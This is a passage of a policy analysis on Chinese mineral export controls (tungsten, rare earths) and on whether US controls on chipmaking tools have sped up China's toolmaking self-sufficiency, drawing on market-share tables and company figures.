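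Fabs can use molybdenum instead of tungsten for some contacts and word lines. China restricts molybdenum too, but the United States, Chile and Peru mine large amounts of it, so buyers have more alternative suppliers. But a chipmaker could not switch quickly, because it would first have to develop new deposition and etching steps.

If China also stopped exporting tungsten to South Korea, the danger would be much greater. The Japanese and South Korean companies in the table together make about 5,000 tonnes of gas, well over half the world's supply. They would need about 3,100 tonnes of tungsten a year from outside China. That much tungsten exists outside China, but if the gas makers could not obtain and purify it before stocks ran out, Samsung and SK hynix would depend on Chinese gas to make HBM.

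### Rare earths in chipmaking tools

Rare earths affect chip production mainly through chipmaking tools. A scanner's motors use strong permanent magnets to position the wafer to within nanometres. These magnets often include dysprosium or terbium, which help them stay magnetic when hot. China produces over 90% of processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, and ASML needs the magnets for its machines, according to Reuters (2025).

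If ASML ran out of magnets, deliveries of new scanners would be late. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2025 that the company had stocks and alternatives, though he worried about restrictions lasting several years. Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* reported that he told Bloomberg ASML's supply chain had the materials it needed for "the next couple of months".

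A yttrium shortage could affect existing production sooner. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide because it resists the corrosive gases, and fabs have to replace or recoat the parts as they wear. Yttrium, dysprosium and terbium are among the seven rare earths under China's April 2025 controls, which are still in force.

### China's October 2025 rules

In October 2025 China extended its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad. Pillsbury calls this China's first attempt to apply its export control law to foreign-made goods, in a way that mirrors the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. The text, China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), requires a Chinese licence for exports from one foreign country to another in three cases:

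- a listed foreign product contains listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of the product's value;
- a foreign company made a listed item from Chinese rare earths with Chinese technology for mining, refining, recycling or magnet-making;
- the listed item itself came from China.

The listed products are certain magnets, parts and modules containing them, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of material that a tool vaporises to coat a surface. The rule is therefore narrower than the summary in TrendForce's *China’s Toughest Rare-Earth Rules Hit Global Chip Supply* (2025), which applies the 0.1% test to any foreign-made item. But under guidance attached to the notice, the rule also covers finished goods built from listed parts if the goods themselves meet the 0.1% threshold.

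If a $5,000 motor has magnets containing 100 grams of dysprosium at $300 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth $30, or 0.6% of the motor's price. That is above the 0.1% threshold, so a Japanese supplier would need a Chinese licence to send the motor to the Netherlands. A $180 million EUV scanner would need to contain $180,000 worth of listed rare earths to reach the threshold. At the same price, that is 600 kilograms of dysprosium, far more than a scanner is likely to contain. The rule would therefore affect ASML mostly through its suppliers' shipments.

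The notice sets out how officials should treat applications:

| Buyer or use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreign militaries; companies on Chinese control or watch lists and their majority-owned subsidiaries | Refusal in principle |
| Weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military use | Refusal in principle |
| Logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, memory with 256 or more layers, and the tools and materials to make them | Case by case |
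| Research on AI with potential military uses | Case by case |
| Humanitarian emergencies | No licence; exporter notifies the ministry |

Geopolitechs notes that the chip categories closely resemble those in American rules. Case-by-case review would have let Chinese officials approve magnets for one toolmaker while delaying them for another. The layer count for memory describes flash, because an HBM stack has only 8 or 12 dies. HBM makers would still have needed licences for listed items, but the notice does not single out HBM.

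These rules have hardly been tested in practice. The part covering listed goods from China took effect on 9 October 2025. The two parts covering foreign-made goods were due to follow on 1 December but never took effect, because China's Ministry of Commerce suspended the notice and five related ones on 7 November in *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025).

China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027 only a day before the suspension was due to end, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It could still reinstate the controls then, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce.

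### Has a mineral control reduced accelerator or HBM output?

Companies have reported shortages, but the clearest ones are outside chipmaking. On 28 April 2026 Mitsubishi Materials Hardmetal, a Japanese maker of cutting tools, restricted customers' orders (*Notice on Order Restrictions for Our Products Due to Tungsten Supply Shortages*, 2026). In mid-2025 the chairman of a German machinery association said that rare earths were no longer reaching its members (van Gerven, *Dutch industry feels the pinch of China's rare earth export controls*, 2025).

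| Material | Reported shortage or delay | Price rise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Recycler short of scrap; no Chinese permits for wafers to US customers | More than tripled outside China from early 2025 to April 2026 | $3.1 billion loss to the US economy if China stops all exports |
| Germanium | Chinese exports down by about 80% in two years | About tripled in Europe from 2023 to 2025 | $0.4 billion loss in the same model |
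| Tungsten | Cutting-tool maker restricts orders; gas makers warn chipmakers | Gas tripled in the year to June 2026 | Disruption to gas supply into 2027 |
| Rare earths | German machinery makers short of supplies in 2025 | Not a measure of magnet supply for chip tools | Harm to TSMC, Samsung and ASML from the October 2025 rules |

None of these reports names a plant that made fewer accelerators or HBM stacks because of a Chinese mineral control. Tungsten hexafluoride prices rose, but demand was growing too, so the increases are not evidence of lost output. DIGITIMES's *AI memory demand lifts WF6 prices* (2026) attributed the tighter supply to AI servers and advanced memory. In September, Liu's *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (2026) described memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China as rapidly adding capacity, so they were still planning for growth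 two months after the Japanese gas plants were due to close.

A smaller loss could have gone unreported, and one from a tungsten shortage might not have appeared yet. If a chipmaker had three months of gas in stock when its deliveries stopped in July, it would have run out in October. Accelerators are sold about 12 weeks after logic production starts, so the shortage might not reduce accelerator sales until around the end of the year.

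## Whether tool controls speed up China's self-sufficiency

China's mineral controls push up prices abroad, which makes it easier to finance gallium plants elsewhere. Critics of American policy think controls on chipmaking tools help China's toolmakers in much the same way. Three weeks before the first main US rules, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher argued in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) that wider controls would hurt American companies and might do little to stop Chinese companies from innovating. SMIC had already made 7-nanometre chips with tools designed for 14 nanometres and above.

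Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, has said that American restrictions unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain growth* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, also argues that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance.

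The argument has four steps:

1. Controls guarantee Chinese toolmakers customers, because fabs that could lose their foreign suppliers will accept inferior local tools.
2. With those customers, Chinese toolmakers can catch up within the period that matters.
3. Foreign toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research.
4. The United States and its allies end up with less influence over China's chipmaking and no lasting limit on it.

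Self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools would end the controls' lasting limit on China's AI chip production, even if foreign toolmakers lost no revenue. But the controls speed up self-sufficiency only if Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer customers or made slower progress without them.

### Which Chinese tools the fabs are buying

A fab has good reason to avoid an unproven tool, because a fault can ruin months of work. But the toolmaker can't find all the faults until a fab runs the tool in production. The threat of losing foreign suppliers makes the fab more willing to take the risk. Japan's 2019 export curbs had a similar effect on Samsung, which started using South Korean hydrogen fluoride. Reinsch and colleagues (2024) write in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls have "turbocharged" China's move away from American tools and towards suppliers in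 China and third countries.

The research firm MIR found that Chinese companies' share of China's spending on front-end tools, which process wafers, doubled between 2021 and 2025. *Nikkei* reported MIR's figures, and ifeng relayed the report in *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华"失速"* (2026). The table combines these figures with world market shares from Dohmen and Feldgoise's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

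| Type of tool | Chinese makers' share in China, 2021 | Chinese makers' share in China, 2025 | Chinese makers' share of the world market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 10% | 37% | 10.2%, including cleaning |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% | 10.2%, including etching |
| Deposition | – | About 26% (implied) | 9.8% |
| Polishing | – | About 34% (implied) | 12.6% |
| Lithography | – | About 0.5% (implied) | 0.2% |
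| All front-end tools | 10% | 21% | – |
| Packaging and testing | 19% | 36% | – |

The implied figures are the world shares divided by 37%, China's share of world spending on chipmaking tools. This calculation assumes that China buys the same share of every type of tool and that Chinese toolmakers export almost nothing. For etching and cleaning together, the result is 28%, a little below MIR's figures. In early 2026, China's chip industry association put the domestic share below 25% for measurement tools and ion implanters. Yole Group, a market-research firm, also lists the machines that process photoresist among the weak areas.

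Reports that give an overall share of 35% are based on the number of tools installed, not their sales value. The Chinese research firm Jiwei found that Chinese tools made up 35% of those installed in 2025 but about 23% by sales value, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese tool cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one. The installed share was 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). A rise of ten percentage points in a year is too large for the entire stock of machines in Chinese fabs, so the figures probably cover new installations.

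New production lines use more Chinese equipment, up to 40% according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the flash-memory maker YMTC is aiming for 70%, although its advanced products still depend on foreign tools. A fab with 70% Chinese equipment could still be unable to expand if it cannot buy one of the foreign tools it needs.

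### Would the customers have come anyway?

China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and launched Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in high-tech manufacturing, the following year. Beijing is now trying to do without American AI chips even when it could buy them, according to Rhodium Group. A government willing to forgo available chips could also press its fabs to buy Chinese tools even if there were no foreign controls.

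According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese companies are switching to domestic versions of ordinary chips because they want to protect themselves against new controls, their government presses them to switch, and the domestic products have improved. The same reasons probably apply to chipmaking tools. A worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment has also led more Chinese companies to look for suppliers at home (이).

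Industrial policy explains why China wanted domestic tools, but the controls may also have had an effect. A fab manager could put off a government target for years as long as Lam Research was willing to sell, but waiting became much riskier after the October 2022 controls.

### Yuliangsheng's scanner and its German lenses

Catching up is hardest in lithography. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop China's first advanced DUV machine, which SMIC and Huawei are testing on their production lines. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huawei finances the suppliers and persuades fabs to try their products. Yuliangsheng grew out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that the newspaper has linked to Huawei, though Huawei denies any affiliation.

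Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, says that a prototype achieves nothing by itself and that thousands of suppliers and customers have to work together. He describes Huawei's role as "project management". *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) also describes the company as a central organiser. China lacked such an organiser before, and Huawei had little reason to become one while it could buy chips from TSMC. Huawei's new role is some of the better evidence that American restrictions changed what Chinese companies did.

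Stanciuc reports that Yuliangsheng's scanner has projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss, even though Zeiss names ASML as its only customer for such optics. If Yuliangsheng took the lenses from existing ASML scanners, China would lose an old scanner for each new one it built. SMEE, China's longest-established scanner maker, claims that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage is a poor measure of independence, because the lack of one imported lens or laser could still stop SMEE from completing a machine.

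Chen reported in July 2026 that China had begun manufacturing immersion scanners (*China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools*). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts production at about five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At five a year, replacing the estimated 350 immersion scanners already in China would take about 70 years.

Five machines a year would matter more for AI chips alone. By the earlier calculation, one ASML immersion scanner can pattern roughly 3,500 7-nanometre wafers a month. Five Chinese scanners that worked as well would add 17,500 wafers a month, close to the lower estimate of SMIC's total advanced capacity. Early models will probably be slower and less accurate, but even at half the speed, the 20 scanners built over four years would add 35,000 wafers a month.

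The economist Samirul Ariff Othman says in Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (2026) that China now has to show it can make the machines reliably and achieve competitive yields. A scanner can pass a demonstration but be useless in a fab if it stops every few hours or its overlay error drifts, and a fab needs months of production data to find out whether it has these problems.

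### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. According to James, it had still made no chips in August 2026.

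ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Chinese engineers should need less time, since they know that the method works and can study the result. But even if a laboratory made a few chips in 2028, SMIC still could not produce large numbers of accelerator dies that year. SMIC would also need machines that run almost continuously, as well as suitable masks and photoresist.

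China may be able to produce better AI chips before it has its own EUV machines, as Yu argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (2026). The ASML scanners already in China give its fabs time to improve multiple patterning and replace other tools.

### Where the three-year stockpile figure comes from

According to the *Financial Times*, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML DUV machines for their planned expansion over at least the next three years. In September 2026 several outlets reported this as Chinese chipmakers having enough ASML machines for three years. TransMedia's *CXMT e YMTC ya cuentan con máquinas EUV basadas en ASML* (2026) cites the *Financial Times*, but its title wrongly calls the machines EUV.

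A company that plans to install 20 scanners a year and has 60 in storage can keep expanding for three years without further deliveries. This estimate does not apply to SMIC or Huawei's fabs, and it does not cover spare parts. Stored scanners would be less useful if the MATCH Act's servicing ban took effect, because their owners would have to install and maintain them without ASML.

A fab with 60 ASML scanners in storage has less reason to try one from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng, which therefore gets fewer customers now. But the stockpile also lets the fab keep expanding until about 2029, when Chinese scanners may be good enough to replace foreign ones. Letting fabs stock up before a control takes effect therefore weakens the control, even if it also slows Chinese toolmakers.

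### Foreign toolmakers' sales and research

Japanese companies provide the clearest evidence of lost sales. Five large Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell by 12% to 1.47 trillion yen in the year to March 2026, according to *Nikkei* figures reported by ifeng. Sales in China fell by 20% for the three that make front-end tools (Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Kokusai Electric). China's total spending on tools hardly changed in 2025, which suggests that the Japanese companies lost orders to competitors.

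China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from half in the second quarter of 2024 to 27% in early 2026. Some of that fall probably reflects stockpiling in 2024, when Chinese fabs were buying ahead of tighter rules. Sales from that period are therefore a poor guide to what the company would have earned without controls.

American toolmakers face stricter rules but did better in China. Applied Materials' revenue from China rose by about 20% in the year to the quarter that ended in April 2026, based on its total revenue and China's share. KLA's rose from $796 million to about $820 million in the year to the quarter that ended in March. Both companies can still sell many tools for making older chips.

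These results appear to conflict with a European Commission study that Klement (2026) discusses in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*. He reports that American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% after the controls began and that other countries supplied the equipment China needed. But export data and company sales measure different things. When Applied Materials assembles a tool in South Korea and ships it to China, the company's revenue includes the sale, but US export statistics don't.

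None of these figures shows that foreign toolmakers have cut research. A company that earns 30% of its revenue in China and loses half of those sales would see its total revenue fall by 15%. Its research budget would fall by 15% too if it always spends the same share of revenue on research. Demand for AI chips has so far prevented such a drop at Lam Research, whose total revenue rose by 24% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. A long slump in chip demand would be a better test of whether lost Chinese sales lead to less research.

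Chinese toolmakers also have to pay for research. Yole Group's *China cracking global market for chip making equipment* estimates that their sales have grown by 30% to 40% a year, compared with about 10% for Western and Japanese companies. At 35% and 10%, their sales would double relative to those of foreign competitors about every three and a half years. But Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that while nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by 13.9% to 49.1%, most did not improve their gross margins. The industry may therefore need state money to keep catching up.

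### The September studies

*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that a new study had found the controls helped Chinese companies. The study was probably by the bank Morgan Stanley, because *Санкции США оказали неожиданно положительное влияние на Китай* (24 Kanal, 2026) credited the bank with the same finding a day later. Morgan Stanley found that the number of Chinese companies closing gaps in technology supply chains had doubled.

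A count of companies is weak evidence for the headline claim. It gives a maker of simple valves the same weight as a maker of scanner lenses, and a company can spend years trying to fill a gap in supply before a fab buys its product. The number of companies would also probably have grown without controls, because China was already subsidising these industries.

In a paper published in *Science* the same month, Wang Yanbo of the University of Hong Kong and his co-authors looked more directly at how companies responded. They followed Chinese companies that the United States put on the Entity List between 2010 and 2022. After being listed, the companies cited 72.3% more scientific papers in their patents on average, according to Huxiu. Those that published research increased their output of international papers by 85.2%. The researchers' explanation is that companies cut off from foreign products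 and patents turned to public science to develop their own.

Companies that depended more on American technology responded more strongly, as expected if the restrictions caused the change. But the study compares companies before and after they were added to the list, during a period when Chinese companies' science-citing patents in the United States increased 13.4-fold, so some of the rise would have happened anyway. Companies can also cite more research and still be far from building a working scanner, and the paper acknowledges that listed companies bore short-term costs.

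### Comparing tools instead of countries

No one can observe how China's toolmakers would have developed without the controls. Makioka and Zhang could compare Japan's chemical exports to South Korea with its exports to other countries, but no country similar to China had the same subsidies and kept free access to foreign tools. Chinese companies also began preparing before each rule took effect, which makes it unreliable to compare their progress before and after that date.

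Comparing types of tool provides some evidence. American companies sell much of the world's etching equipment and have needed licences to supply advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. Japanese companies are strong in cleaning equipment, and their controls began nine months later and cover fewer sales. Between 2021 and 2025 the Chinese share rose by 27 percentage points in etching and seven in cleaning, which is consistent with earlier, stricter controls encouraging substitution. However, the Chinese share was higher in cleaning to begin with, and Chinese etching companies were already improving. An earlier CSET study, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), found that China's share of the world dry-etching market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024.

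Sales of packaging and testing tools suggest that the controls are not the main reason Chinese toolmakers have gained market share in China. The controls mostly don't cover these tools, yet Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases in China rose from 19% to 36%. Their share of front-end tool purchases grew by almost the same proportion, from 10% to 21%, when it should have grown much faster if the controls were the main cause. However, packaging tools are generally easier to make, and their buyers may have feared that controls would eventually reach them too.

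Chinese toolmakers hold their largest share of the world market in polishing machines, which are not among the 23 types of tool that Japan controls. China has been unable to buy EUV scanners since 2019, longer than most other tools, and has no commercial model of its own. Technical difficulty therefore seems to explain much more of the difference in China's progress between tools than the date of the controls does. The controls probably sped up purchases of Chinese tools that were nearly good enough, but made less difference where no such tool existed.

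### A delay as the aim

Supporters of controls can accept that China will eventually make its own tools. Rhodium Group explains that Anthropic, the American AI company, and other supporters of tough controls argue that the US lead in computing power matters most for a limited time. They think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, giving the leading country an advantage that a later increase in China's chip production could not undo. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) agrees that controls can delay China but doubts that they can secure a lasting American lead. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

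Rhodium Group's scenarios show why timing matters. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States has than Chinese companies can use:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China that allow more access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

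The American lead is larger under strict enforcement in every column. But the scenarios assume that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chip production grows, while critics of controls believe that strict controls make fast growth more likely. If strict controls led to fast growth and looser ones to slow growth, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, though its lead in 2027 would still have been larger under strict controls. Whether strict controls were worthwhile would then depend on how much the years before 2030 mattered. The scenarios are also only indirect evidence about tool controls, because the policies they compare mostly concern smuggled chips, chip sales and rented computing power.

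Others believe that the controls on tools have been too loose to cause much delay. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, projects that China's several hundred DUV machines will be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. It recommends stopping China from buying and upgrading older scanners. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* recommends countrywide controls, including on the components of chipmaking tools. Controls on components could slow Chinese toolmakers, which rely on foreign parts, even if every Chinese fab wanted to buy their machines.

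Partial controls may have benefited China, because they gave its fabs a reason to prepare for a cut-off but still let them spend $38 billion with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024. Critics see this as a reason to loosen the controls, while the House committee sees it as a reason to close the gaps quickly. Closing them would reduce China's chip output most if the fabs had used up their stockpiles and Chinese scanners were not yet ready.
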